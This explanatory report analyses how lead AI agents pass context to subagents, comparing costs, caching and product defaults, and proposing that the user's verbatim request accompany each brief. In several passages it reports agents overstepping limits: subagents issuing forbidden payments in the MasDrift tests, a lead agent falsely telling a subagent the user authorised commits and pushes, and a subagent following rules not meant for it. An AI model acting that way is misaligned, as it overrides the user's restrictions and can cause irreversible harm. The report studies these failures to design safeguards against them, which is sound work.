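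In Chroma's interview *Dex Horthy on Agents and Context Engineering* (2025), agent developer Dex Horthy suggests an alternative. He had tried having Claude Sonnet direct the work and the larger Opus handle difficult questions, but Opus was slow because it opened every file itself. He proposes having the faster model identify the relevant files and an ordinary program put their full text into one prompt for the stronger model. The stronger model would then read the unaltered files without the rest of the history, but it could miss a file that the faster model hadn't recognized as relevant.

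Cognition's two findings are compatible because the agents have different jobs. A reviewer of finished work is useful partly because it hasn't accepted the coding agent's assumptions, and it has the complete code to examine. An adviser on unfinished work has to know what the other agent is trying to do, what it has already tried and why it is stuck, and much of that information is only in the conversation history.

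A subagent researching provider A needs the user's conditions and any decisions that affect its part, but probably not the lead agent's searches on provider C. Ruan and colleagues tested subagents that carry out parts of a task, using 50 problems from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The subagents scored higher with context selected by the lead agent than with the full context or none. This is evidence that well-selected context works better than a full copy, but it doesn't show whether to quote or paraphrase the user, because the selected context could have included either.

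## What does each option cost in tokens, money and time?

A language model retains nothing between calls, so at each step the program resends the subagent's starting input, the tool calls so far and their results. A subagent that makes 12 model calls therefore processes its starting input 12 times, and the builder pays each time.

### The price of a starting input

If N subagents make T calls each, a starting input of p tokens adds N × T × p tokens of reading. Software can copy the user's request or the conversation into that input without a model writing anything. A brief of b tokens also has to be written, usually once for each subagent, which adds N × b output tokens. With c_in and c_out as the prices of input and output, the costs are:

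copied text = N × T × p × c_in

briefs = N × T × b × c_in + N × b × c_out

In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to four subagents that make 12 calls each, which is within the range Anthropic suggests for a direct comparison.

| Starting input | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
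|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request (150 tokens) | 7,200 | 0 | $0.014 | $0.002 |
| Brief (600 tokens) | 28,800 | 2,400 | $0.082 | $0.033 |
| Request and brief | 36,000 | 2,400 | $0.096 | $0.035 |
| Full history (60,000 tokens) | 2,880,000 | 0 | $5.76 | $0.29 |

Adding the request to a brief costs about 1.5 cents for all four subagents, or 0.2 cents with caching. If the lead agent retyped the request into each brief instead of letting software copy it, the extra output would add 0.6 cents.

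The subagents' own research costs far more. Anthropic estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. If a subagent opens one page after each call except the last, its second call includes one page, its third includes two, and its twelfth includes eleven. That comes to 165,000 tokens for one subagent and 660,000 for four, or $1.32 without caching. Passing on the user's request would increase this total by about 1%, and the briefs would increase it by about 4%. The full history would make it more than five times as large.

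Sonnet 5.5 has no surcharge for long inputs, so cost rises in proportion to the length of the history. A history of 300,000 tokens would cost $28.80 without caching. Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so Sonnet 5.5 is only about 13% cheaper than Sonnet 4.6 for reading a given document, even though its price per token is a third lower.

### When a fork can reuse the cache

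Prompt caching changes the cost of the full history more than that of the other options. Storing text in Sonnet 5.5's cache for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input. Each later reading costs $0.10 per million, a twentieth of the ordinary price, compared with a tenth for most other Claude models. The $0.29 in the table assumes that the lead agent's calls have already stored the conversation, so the forks only need to read it from the cache. Even then, the history costs almost nine times as much as the briefs and over 100 times as much as the request.

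A fork can reuse the cache only if its input begins with exactly the same text as the lead agent's. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a change anywhere in the cached text makes the provider reprocess everything after it. Claude Code therefore puts the system prompt and tool definitions first, then the project's instruction files, then the conversation. In Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*, a design note for a coding agent, each fork adds its own instruction, such as "Research A", only after the shared text.

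A specialist subagent with its own system prompt can't reuse the lead agent's cache, even if it receives the whole conversation word for word, because the two inputs differ from the beginning. A fork that runs on a different model can't either, since each model has its own cache. On most Claude models, changing the effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a response, also prevents reuse. If no usable cache exists, the total cost would be $0.43 if one subagent stored the history for the other three to read, or $0.86 if each had to store its own copy.

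Switching to a cheaper model can still make sense. Ordinary input costs $0.10 per million tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5, the same price as cached input on Sonnet 5.5. Four Haiku subagents could therefore read the 60,000-token history for $0.29 without caching. But Haiku's prices are five times higher for any request over 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count toward that limit. A subagent that started with a 95,000-token history would pass the limit on its third average web page, while one that started with a 600-token brief could open about 40 pages before reaching it.

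According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache also expires five minutes after the start of a request, though each use restarts the clock at no extra charge. If the model takes four minutes to respond, the next request has to begin within about a minute. If a fork runs a ten-minute test between calls, its cache may expire, and storing the 60,000 tokens again would cost $0.15. A one-hour cache avoids this, but writing to it costs twice the ordinary input price.

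The lead agent's cache can also expire while it waits for subagents that have fresh contexts. Forks may prevent this, because they reset the cache's expiry timer each time they read the shared history.

### What Anthropic's token multiples include

People arguing about subagents often cite much larger figures than these. In 2025, Anthropic reported that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The systems do different work, since a chat may answer a quick question while a research system runs dozens of searches. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down into starting inputs, search results and written output, or say how many tokens came from a cache. Even with one-line briefs, a system could use 15 times as many tokens as a chat if its subagents opened enough pages.

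Anthropic's January 2026 article gives a more useful comparison. In the company's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks. Anthropic attributes the increase to agents holding copies of the same context, exchanging messages to coordinate, and summarizing results for one another. It doesn't say how much each contributes, so a builder can't tell from these figures how many tokens would be saved by shortening the starting inputs.

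The finding that token use explained 80% of the variance on BrowseComp has a similar limitation. Total token use includes both tokens used to read new pages and tokens used to reread an old conversation. In the worked example, using forks adds 2.88 million tokens of reading but no searches. If agents that use more tokens do better because they search more, those extra tokens won't help.

Builders can keep the user's request and cut other text that several agents would otherwise each read. For example, Anthropic starts Claude Code's Explore and Plan subagents without the project's instruction files, to keep research fast and inexpensive.

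In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, Garg (2026) traced the overhead in one Claude Code session where four subagents were restructuring part of a program. Two of them worked in the same area, so each had to learn the same design and testing conventions before starting. Garg concluded that the work had been divided too finely, and that tasks requiring the same knowledge should usually stay with one agent. Longer briefs might have saved some of the duplicated reading, but he didn't test this.

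Garg was more surprised that when the lead agent checked on the subagents, a tool twice returned a full transcript instead of a short status report. Each transcript contained tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output. The lead agent ranked these checks above the duplicated work in token use. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, so he treats that ranking as a hypothesis, and the article gives no measured overhead.

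Builders pay for the lead agent to read the transcript again at every later call, although Garg describes the token bill as a one-time cost and the clutter in the lead agent's context as lasting. A 30,000-token transcript that stayed in context for 20 calls would add 600,000 tokens of reading, which would cost $1.20 at Sonnet 5.5's ordinary price or about $0.13 with caching. A builder who keeps briefs short but lets subagents return everything they read may save very little.

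### How long the user waits

A lead agent has to write a brief before the subagent can start. At an assumed 80 tokens a second, writing four 600-token briefs takes 30 seconds. The lead agent writes almost nothing if it forwards the user's request or forks the conversation.

Long inputs cause a different delay, because the model has to process them before it can respond. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reports a wait of 11.5 seconds before the model began to answer a question about a 100,000-token book. Caching reduced this to 2.4 seconds. With a 10,000-token prompt, the wait was 1.6 seconds even without caching. Over 12 calls, the longer prompt would therefore take about two minutes more than the shorter one without caching, but about ten seconds more with it. Current models will have different speeds, but a fork that can't use the cache is still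 likely to be slower and more expensive.

How the work is divided can affect the total time more than either delay. In Garg's session, three subagents took about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes. They ran at the same time, so he waited about 12 minutes instead of about 25. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running subagents and their tool calls in parallel had cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. In its 2026 article, however, it said that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than single agents because they do so much more work.

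### Shorter histories that saved little

A brief can be seen as a compressed version of the lead agent's history, so research on compression may show whether passing on less text saves money. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 ways of managing an agent's history on coding and command-line tasks. They differed in how they shortened the history, when they did so and how much they removed. With three open models and three attempts at each task, the comparison took nearly 35,000 runs.

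Every method saved tokens with Qwen3.5-35B, but the savings in money and time were often smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, methods that used about 60% of the original tokens cost 71% to 95% as much and took 79% to 100% as long. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, some methods used a third of the tokens but took 20% to 80% longer.

Caching is part of the explanation. A system that keeps changing the history keeps losing the cache, so it is charged full price for text it could have reused. Clearing old tool results only when the history grew past a limit reduced the cost to 71% of the original. Clearing them after every step reduced it only to 95%, although the agent solved about as many tasks. Satish and colleagues assumed cached input cost a tenth of the ordinary price. On Sonnet 5.5 it costs a twentieth, so losing the cache would be an even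 greater disadvantage.

Across the three models, methods that cleared tool results after every step needed 10% to 27% more calls than keeping the full history. In successful Terminal-Bench runs with the four methods that relied on summaries alone, summarizing took up 28% to 46% of the time.

A brief should avoid the caching problem, because it stays the same once the subagent has started. But it reduces cost by a smaller percentage than it reduces tokens. In the worked example, the subagents read 1% as many tokens from the briefs as from the full history, but with caching the briefs cost 11% as much. Most of that cost comes from writing the briefs.

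Satish and colleagues compressed a single agent's own history, and every method kept the system prompt and the task instruction word for word. The study therefore can't show whether a subagent needs the user's words.

### Looking up what the brief left out

Missing information can also make an agent do extra work. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Shuyu Liu, 2026) tested this in a simulated planning environment, where an agent had 24 turns to complete ten tasks with hidden constraints. For example, a task might have to wait for another to finish, or a resource might be in use. The agent could look up some information with retrieval tools but learned other constraints only when an attempt failed.

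When the system dropped older turns to cut the history to a fifth of its length, GPT-5.5 averaged 63.9 retrieval calls per run, up from 21.0 with the full history. Measuring only completed tasks would have missed this extra work, because GPT-5.5 completed 85% of tasks with the shorter history and 80% with the full one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The choice of what to keep mattered more than the length. With a DeepSeek model, dropping older turns led to 55.1 retrieval calls and 72% completion. A summary of the observed facts, within the same token limit, led to 19.5 calls and 83% completion, about the same as the full history. Liu's program extracted these facts automatically from a simple environment, so a lead agent summarizing a real conversation may not do as well. In a second environment, where the agent could observe the relevant facts again, dropping older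 turns did not cause a surge in retrieval calls.

In the payroll task, if the brief left out provider A's price list, the subagent would likewise have to find it again. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, opening one more average page near the end of a 12-call run costs about a cent with caching. A cached fork costs about 6.4 cents more per subagent than a brief, so it would have to save about seven such lookups per subagent to pay for itself.

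### When forwarding the request pays for itself

If the lead agent notices that its brief left out a condition, it may have to start the subagent again. Suppose the second attempt also takes 12 calls, opens 11 pages and needs a new 600-token brief. With caching, the pages cost about 8 cents and the brief about 1 cent. The subagent's output would add to that cost.

Extra starting input pays for itself when

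d × R > C,

where C is its cost per subagent, R is the cost of repeating the work, and d is how much it reduces the chance of a repeat. Forwarding the request costs about $0.0005 per subagent with caching, and a repeat costs about $0.09. The request therefore has to prevent a repeat for only 0.6% of subagents, or about one in 170. Without caching, the figure is about 1%.

Replacing the brief with a fork has to prevent many more repeats to break even. A cached fork must reduce the chance of a repeat by about 70 percentage points, and an uncached fork must prevent about four repeats per subagent. A fork may still be worth using on a difficult problem where each failed attempt takes hours, since R would then be much larger.

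No published experiment has measured d for the user's request. The hand-off losses in AppSci-Bench were far more common than one in 170, but forwarding the user's words wouldn't have prevented most of them.

The request could also make d negative by confusing the subagent about its scope. If the subagent for provider A researched all three providers, it might make 36 calls instead of 12. Because each call rereads all the earlier pages, three times as many calls mean almost ten times as much reading. With caching, the cost of the pages would rise from about $0.08 to $0.37. One such mistake would cancel the savings from about three avoided repeats, so a clear assignment affects the bill much more than the request's 150 tokens do.

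These calculations count only mistakes that someone notices. If the subagent's input omits the requirement that data stay in the EU and the lead agent doesn't catch the omission, the work won't be repeated. The user may then sign a contract with a provider that stores employees' records outside the EU, and switching providers would cost far more than any starting input in the table.

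## What do agent products and frameworks pass on today?

Although passing on the user's request takes few tokens, agent products rarely add it to a brief automatically. Their subagents usually start with either a brief and none of the conversation, or the whole conversation. Some products let the lead agent choose between these for each task.

Four companies' documentation is clear enough to compare what their products pass to subagents. Anthropic describes this for Claude Code, and Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* covers Hermes. Letta's *Subagents* covers the company's coding agent, Letta Code. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* covers a beta feature of the Responses API, which developers use to send requests to OpenAI's models. The dates in the table are those of the documentation.

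| Subagent | Source and date | Starting input by default | Do the user's exact words reach it? | What can be changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent | Anthropic, November 2026 | The lead agent's brief, the subagent's own system prompt and, usually, project instruction files | Only if the lead agent copies them | System prompt, preloaded skills, whether instruction files load |
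| Claude Code, fork | Anthropic, November 2026 | The whole conversation, with the lead agent's system prompt and tools | Yes, unless a summary has replaced them | Users can start forks themselves; developers can forbid them |
| Hermes, ordinary subagent | Nous Research, October 2026 | A goal, some context and project instruction files | Only if the lead agent copies them | The lead agent can attach images and specify an output format |
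| Hermes, `/review` | Nous Research, October 2026 | The last ten messages, without tool results, and project instruction files | If they are in those ten messages | The user can add instructions |
| Letta Code | Letta, May 2026 | The whole conversation | Yes, unless a summary has replaced them | `fork_context: false` leaves only the lead agent's prompt |
| OpenAI's Responses API | OpenAI, July 2026 | The lead agent's message and as much history as it chooses | Depends on that choice | Developers can add instructions about delegation |

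Devin isn't in the table because Yan's April 2026 post doesn't specify what a Devin reads first when another Devin starts it.

### Hermes: a goal and some context

In Hermes, the lead agent starts a subagent by calling the `delegate_task` tool and filling in two text fields, `goal` and `context`. Hermes builds the subagent's instructions from these fields, and as of October 2026 no other text from the conversation reaches the subagent.

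Nous Research's bad call has the goal "Fix the error" and no context. The good call's goal is also short, but its `context` field holds the details of the error. A user whose program crashed might well type "Fix the error", so the bad call could be a word-for-word copy of the user's request. In that case, the lead agent would have learned the details that make the good call useful by reading the code.

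The December 2026 version of Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work* also shows how a user's request becomes a set of briefs. The user asks for research on the current state of WebAssembly outside the browser, the adoption of RISC-V server chips in 2025, and practical uses of quantum computing. (WebAssembly is a format for running programs, and RISC-V is a chip design.) The user adds, "Focus on recent developments and key players."

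The user gave a year for RISC-V but not for WebAssembly. The calls leave the year out of the RISC-V goal and add it to the WebAssembly one, "Research WebAssembly outside the browser in 2025". None of the three briefs contains the sentence about recent developments and key players. The quantum computing brief includes a similar request, for "key companies". The WebAssembly brief names Wasmtime and Wasmer, two programs the user never mentioned.

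This example contains a substitution, an omission and several additions. The changes would probably do little damage, and the two program names may even help, but the RISC-V subagent could reasonably report on the wrong year. Nous Research may have written the example by hand instead of copying it from a real run, but it appears in a guide to good delegation.

In another example from the same guide, the lead agent passes on the request more faithfully. The user asks for a security review covering four kinds of problem, and wants the agent to fix what it finds and run the tests. The brief includes all four problems and both instructions, then adds the relevant files, the project's software and the command that runs the tests. The user's list of problems is already specific, so the lead agent has little reason to reinterpret it.

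Hermes handles pictures differently. The lead agent can choose up to eight images to attach to a task, such as a screenshot the user sent or a design the program should match. If the subagent's model can process images, it receives the pictures themselves. Nous Research recommends this for visual tasks because text alone isn't enough. This reasoning resembles the argument for forwarding the user's words verbatim, since a lead agent that describes a screenshot has to guess which details will matter.

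If the lead agent realizes it left something out, it can send a correction with the `steer` action. Hermes adds the text to the subagent's latest tool result, and the subagent reads it before its next step. If the subagent finishes before reading the correction, Hermes notes this in the result it returns. In the payroll task, a lead agent that sent the rule about EU data late could therefore tell whether the report on provider A had taken it into account or needed to be redone.

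#### The last ten messages

Hermes has one command, `/review`, that automatically passes on part of the conversation. The command starts a subagent to check recent work and gives it the last ten messages between the user and the lead agent, leaving out tool results and system messages. The subagent also receives the full text of any instructions the user types after the command, such as "focus on security".

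This selection would suit the payroll task well. The subagent would see both of the user's messages and the reply between them that named providers A, B and C, so it could work out that "the second one" meant B. It wouldn't have to read the lead agent's web pages. In a longer session, however, the original request could be more than ten messages back, and the reviewer would see only the later discussion of it.

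Nous Research's reviewer can judge the work by opening the files and running the code, as well as by reading the messages. Cognition, by contrast, gives its code reviewer none of the earlier conversation.

When Hermes runs a single command and exits, it can start only two subagents in total by default. Nous Research explains that in benchmark runs of this kind, the lead agent mostly used subagents to review the lead agent's work, and each subagent started fresh, so it had to reread the project at extra cost.

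### Letta Code and Codex: the conversation by default

As of May 2026, Letta Code's `Agent` tool, unlike Hermes, gives a subagent a copy of the main agent's conversation by default. If the call sets `fork_context` to false, the subagent gets only the prompt. A lead agent that doesn't account for what context the subagent needs therefore passes on too much in Letta Code and too little in Hermes.

Letta's subagents have their own system prompts, tools and models even when they inherit the conversation. A specialized subagent can therefore see everything the user said, but processing that history can be expensive because a different system prompt can prevent the subagent from reusing the lead agent's cache.

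Codex reportedly copies the conversation by default too, although OpenAI's guides to it don't establish this. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a setup guide from June 2026, lists the fields that define a custom subagent, including a name, a description and `developer_instructions`, but gives no setting for the conversation history. In *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*, a developer's blog post from May 2026, Vaughan writes that Codex's tool for starting subagents has a `fork_turns` parameter that defaults to "all".

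Codex rejects a call that asks for both the full history and a different type of agent, model or level of reasoning effort. Vaughan calls this the most common problem with the feature in production. For example, a developer who has defined a specialist reviewer on a cheaper model can't start it without also changing `fork_turns`.

A different problem appeared in May 2026 in Trellis, a tool that works with Codex. A subagent given the full history could see the lead agent's calls to start subagents, and it then followed rules meant for the lead agent. Trellis now has Codex set `fork_turns` to "none". The lead agent's actions, not the user's words, caused this confusion about scope. The problem fits LangChain's decision to remove handoff messages from what its specialists read.

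In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that 360 subagents that each inherited a long conversation used 2.6 times as much of the allowance as 352 that ran in a new session on another machine. The user considered the setups equivalent, but the comparison was informal, and differences in the work could account for some of the gap. Another user, who had Codex examine its own source code, agreed that subagents inherit "all" of the conversation by default, but added that the copied history leaves some material out.

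### Claude Code and OpenAI's API: the lead agent chooses

In Claude Code, the lead agent starts a subagent with the `Agent` tool. It writes the brief in the `prompt` field and can name a kind of subagent in `subagent_type`. If that value is "fork", the subagent receives the whole conversation. Otherwise, it starts without the conversation.

A developer can also give an ordinary subagent its own instructions, restrict its tools and run it on another model, whereas a fork is a copy of the lead agent and keeps the same instructions, tools and model. A payroll team with a specialist subagent for Spanish employment law would therefore have to choose between that subagent's instructions and the full conversation. The lead agent could give the specialist a long brief, but it would still have to decide what to include.

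An ordinary subagent in Claude Code also doesn't receive some information about the user that isn't in the conversation. This includes auto memory, Anthropic's name for notes Claude Code can save from earlier sessions, and the output style the user chose for the agent's responses. If Claude had noted in an earlier session that the user wanted prices in euros, the subagent wouldn't know unless the lead agent included this in the brief.

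The lead agent still writes the brief when a user names a subagent directly. In Claude Code, a user can type `@` and select a subagent, which guarantees that it runs, but Anthropic explains that the message still goes to Claude, which writes the subagent's prompt. The Cursor user whose short message became a long list of procedures had expected naming the subagent to pass the message on, but that wouldn't happen in Claude Code either.

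Claude Code prevents one kind of error in the Cursor case, where the lead agent told the subagent that the user had authorized commits and pushes. In Claude Code, a message from another agent doesn't count as the user's approval when an action is waiting for permission, and it can't change a subagent's permission settings. This protects the user only if the action needs permission. If the session already allowed the agent to send email, the instruction "Don't contact any of them" would still have to be included in the brief.

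Claude Code's subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, so the user's words may be rewritten several times. A fork copies the conversation of the agent that started it, so a fork of an ordinary subagent would contain that subagent's brief and later work, but not the user's original messages. Forks can't start further forks.

#### OpenAI's `fork_turns`

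OpenAI's API gives the lead agent a similar choice. To start a subagent, the lead agent supplies a task name, a message and a value for `fork_turns`. OpenAI automatically tells it, "You can decide how much context you want to propagate to your sub-agents", but gives it no criteria. The example in the July 2026 guide sets `fork_turns` to "all", but the guide doesn't state a default.

Developers can't edit these automatic instructions, but they can add their own. OpenAI gives two sample additions about when to use subagents. One tells the lead agent to use them only if the user asks, and the other encourages it to use them whenever parallel work would help. A developer could also add instructions about when to pass on the full history or quote the user, but this would work only if the model followed them.

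Each message between agents has a label giving its type, task and sender. A subagent can therefore tell that its assignment came from the lead agent, unlike LangChain's calendar subagent, which received the lead agent's text as if a user had typed it. But the label covers the whole message, so the subagent still can't tell which details came from the user.

Developers may not be able to tell either. In the version described in the July guide, OpenAI encrypts the message that assigns the task, so a developer can see that the lead agent started a subagent and how much history it passed on, but not what the brief contained. The newer version, described in OpenAI's October 2026 guide, gives developers the text of messages between agents "when available" and lets them look up each subagent's saved history. Claude Code and Hermes both save a record of each subagent's work on the user's computer.

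### Text that the lead agent doesn't rewrite

Even systems that rely on briefs pass some text to subagents unchanged. Most Claude Code subagents load the project's CLAUDE.md files, where users write standing instructions. Hermes similarly gives subagents a project's instruction files, so that they follow the project's conventions without rediscovering them.

A user's exact words can therefore reach a subagent if they are in one of these files. A company that always keeps employee data in the EU could put that rule in the project's instructions, and an ordinary Claude Code subagent would read it regardless of how the lead agent worded the brief. If the user typed the rule into the conversation instead, it would reach the subagent only if the lead agent included it in the brief. The files are less suitable for a condition that applies to one task, such as dropping provider B, because later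 sessions would load it too.

Like the built-in Explore and Plan subagents, a custom subagent in Claude Code can skip these files if a developer sets `omitClaudeMd` to true. Anthropic argues that most rules don't need to reach these subagents because the lead agent still has the full instructions when it reads their results. If a subagent does need a rule, such as to ignore a particular folder, Anthropic advises users to repeat it when they ask Claude to delegate. The rule then depends on Claude including it in the brief and rewording it accurately, whereas the file would have passed it on unchanged.

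Developers can also give subagents reference material. Claude Code's `skills` field loads the full text of selected skills (reusable sets of instructions) into a subagent before it starts. A script that runs Claude Code without a user present can add text to every subagent's system prompt with the option `--append-subagent-system-prompt`. Such a script usually has the request as text, so it could use this option to forward the request verbatim. Anthropic doesn't suggest this use, and the option doesn't affect forks.

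Codex has an experimental feature that divides work among subagents without rewriting the instruction for each one. It starts one subagent for each row of a table and gives it a template in which the words in braces are replaced with values from that row. OpenAI's example template is "Review {path} owned by {owner}", followed by the required output.

In the payroll task, the template could contain all the user's conditions and leave only the provider's name blank. The lead agent might still make a mistake in the template, but the user or developer would have only one text to check, and the two subagents couldn't receive different versions of the rule about EU data. In the proposal for Drupal, the lead agent instead writes each assignment, and the software replaces a placeholder with the user's request. Codex's template works best when the parts of a task differ only in a few values. It wouldn't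 suit a task that needed one subagent to compare prices and another to study employment law.

OpenAI's October 2026 guide also describes a shared file system for the lead agent and its subagents. An application could save the user's request there before the agents start, but each subagent would have to know the file exists and open it.

### How the defaults have changed

Claude Code has moved toward sharing more history with its subagents. In June 2025, Yan wrote that they mostly answered questions without the main agent's context. Anthropic's undated article *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* still presents it as an advantage that a subagent starts fresh, "unburdened by the history of the conversation".

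In the week of 10 August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude could start forks by default in interactive sessions. It said users would no longer have to re-explain the context for a side task. Version 2.1.302 later extended the default to other uses, including applications that developers build on Claude Code's software. The November documentation covers this change. Developers who don't want forks have to turn them off or add a rule that forbids them.

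The new default lets Claude choose a fork, but any other subagent still starts with a brief. Anthropic also cites cost as a reason to fork, since a fork can reuse the lead agent's cache. But a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent only if the fresh one would have to read most of the same material, which wasn't the case in the payroll example.

OpenAI's main reason for using subagents is that test logs and exploration notes can bury useful information in the main conversation. *Subagents*, its May 2026 explanation (which shares its title with the setup guide), cites Chroma's research and recommends moving the noisy work to subagents that return summaries. This keeps new material out of the lead agent's context whether the subagent started with a brief or a full copy of that context.

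Makers have also restricted when agents delegate. According to OpenAI's May and June guides, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. By November 2026, Anthropic was adding a similar instruction to Claude Code's standard system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which delegates more readily than earlier models.

When users have to ask for subagents, their requests are more likely to contain instructions about delegation. OpenAI recommends that users explain how to divide the work, and its example asks for one subagent to check for security risks, another for gaps in the tests and a third for how easy the code is to maintain. A subagent that received those words without a clear assignment might start three more subagents. Codex's default limit on nesting would prevent this, but the July version of OpenAI's API has no fixed limit on depth.

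## How can the request and the brief be combined and tested?

A builder who wants both the user's exact words and a clear division of labor can put both in the starting input. Software copies the request, and the lead agent writes what the request doesn't contain. For the subagent researching provider A, the result might read:

> Software copied the user's messages below. Treat them as background, because they describe the whole job, which several agents share.
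>
> First message: "Compare the three payroll providers on our shortlist for a 40-person company in Portugal and Spain. Data must stay in the EU. Don't contact any of them. Leave out annual contracts unless one is clearly better."
>
> Second message: "Drop the second one, their support was terrible."
>
> Your part: Research provider A only. Another subagent is researching provider C, and the lead agent will compare the two.
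>
> Report: Give A's price in euros per employee per month for 40 employees, its coverage of Portugal and Spain, where it stores data, what customers say about its support, and its contract terms. Give a source for each point and list anything you couldn't find.
>
> Limits: Use public web pages. Don't fill in forms or open accounts. Stop after 12 pages.
>
> References: The shortlist was providers A, B and C, so "the second one" is B. Whether an annual contract is "clearly better" depends on what C offers, so report A's annual terms and let the lead agent decide.
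>
> Conflicts: If these instructions require something the user forbids, don't do it, and tell the lead agent. If they differ from the user's messages in any other way and explain the difference, follow them. If they don't explain it, follow the user and mention the difference in your report. A later message from the user overrides an earlier one.

This is about 240 words, or 320 tokens. The opening statement and the conflict rule are the same for every subagent, so a builder can write them once and have the software add them. The rest covers most of what the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends for a brief: the exact question, the allowed sources and actions, the form of the answer, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty.

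| Element | Failure it should prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | The lead agent omits or weakens a condition | The subagent overlooks the condition |
| The statement that they are background | The subagent takes on the whole comparison | The subagent follows "Compare the three" anyway |
| The subagent's own part | Two subagents research the same provider | The lead agent divides the work badly |
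| The report and limits | The lead agent receives reports it can't compare | The lead agent asks for the wrong things |
| The references | The subagent guesses who "the second one" is | The lead agent misidentifies the provider |
| The conflict rule | The subagent obeys a mistaken instruction | The brief adds something false that contradicts nothing |

An unsupported addition such as "a 40-person technology startup" would cause the last problem, because it doesn't contradict anything the user wrote. A careful subagent could still notice that the detail isn't in the user's messages.

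The lead agent has to resolve the references because it has the rest of the conversation. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a paper on an assistant for phones, gives a similar example. A user sets up three rules for blocking calls and messages, then asks the assistant to turn off "the middle one". The assistant identifies the rule from the order in which the user created the three rules and from the user's explanation about an international delivery. A subagent that received only the last message would have neither clue.

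The software should copy the user's messages from its own record of the conversation. A lead agent that retyped them could change them, and after compaction it might have only a summary. Copying also ensures that the subagent gets the messages even if the lead agent adds no background. In Ruan and colleagues' system, for example, the lead agent must supply an instruction and a model but can leave the context field empty.

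Deciding which messages to copy is harder. The software can forward all of them in a short session, but in a long one, some will concern finished tasks, and one may contain a pasted error log or a list of employees' salaries. A subagent that researches prices doesn't need the salaries and could disclose them through its web tools. The lead agent could select messages by number for the software to copy, but it might leave out one that matters.

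### Who should win when the brief and the request conflict?

Suppose the user wrote, "Don't contact any of them," but the brief told the subagent to ask provider A for a quote if its website gave no price. The subagent can't obey both.

One reason to follow the user is that lead agents make mistakes. In *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, the user complained that the lead agent had added project details that were often out of date or wrong. A subagent that also had the user's message could at least have seen that those details didn't come from the user.

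Using a strong model as the lead agent doesn't remove this risk. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain actions for approval. In one task, agents must check a company's pending vendor payments and draft a batch, but not issue any payment until the user approves. Every agent has the tools to both draft and issue payments. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that judged the transcripts found that the restriction was lost or weakened before it reached the acting agent in 44.7% of multi-agent runs. This was the highest rate among the five models tested, and 92% of the losses happened at the first handoff.

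Sol rarely took a forbidden action despite these losses. But when Sol led subagents running the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, the system took forbidden actions in an average of 24.9% of tasks across four hierarchical arrangements, compared with 1.0% when every agent was Sol. A builder who pairs a strong lead agent with cheaper, weaker subagents therefore has more reason to pass on the user's restrictions.

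A subagent also has reasons to follow the brief. The lead agent may know something that the copied messages don't show. For example, the user might have approved a quote request by clicking a button, or changed the task after the subagent started. The user's messages may also contain text that no longer applies. In the experiments in *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), every request included a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. A subagent told always to follow the request over the brief might enforce that draft.

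In the payroll brief, the lead agent departs from the user's words with good reason when it asks for provider A's annual terms. A subagent that prioritized the user's wording might leave those terms out.

The conflict rule in the example therefore accepts most differences between the brief and the request if the brief explains them. An explanation isn't enough to override something the user forbids, because a mistaken lead agent can also write a convincing one. If the subagent wrongly refuses to contact a provider, the user loses some time, but a message sent by mistake can't be taken back. Xu and colleagues adopt a similar principle, under which delegation can pass on or narrow the user's permission but never widen it.

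Letting each agent narrow permissions can also block necessary work. Xu and colleagues tested a system in which every handoff carried a set of permissions that the next agent could only keep or tighten. It eliminated forbidden actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and reduced completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points, because the lead agents had removed permissions that later work needed. A subagent that can't finish because of a limit set only by the lead agent should therefore report the limit instead of giving up.

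#### Checking actions against the original request

A conflict rule works only if the subagent follows it. Xu and colleagues had more success with a check outside the subagents. A separate agent reads the user's request and the list of tools, then decides for each tool whether the agents can use it now, only after approval, or never. Before any tool call takes effect, the system checks it against these decisions, whatever the subagent's brief contains.

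This check reduced forbidden actions with all six combinations of models. It lowered completion by 1.6 points overall and added 6.6% to 19.3% to the tokens the agents used. During the tests, the system automatically approved every request for confirmation, so the main results don't show how often a real user would refuse or delay the work.

The check uses the original request to screen subagents' actions rather than giving it to them to read. It could stop a subagent from emailing provider A, but not from forgetting to find out where the provider stores its data. The check and the combined starting input address different failures, so a builder could use both.

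### Quoting only the user's conditions

If a request is long, a builder may want to quote only the parts that every subagent must obey. Chen and colleagues built a system in which the lead agent copies each of these requirements word for word and adds a condition that a program can test. For "Data must stay in the EU", the condition could be a list of permitted storage countries.

A program then discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the request. It adds a cryptographic signature to the list, which reveals whether anyone has changed it on its way to other agents. The program later tests the final decision against every item on the list. If the decision fails, the agents get one chance to repair it, and if it fails again, the system refuses to act.

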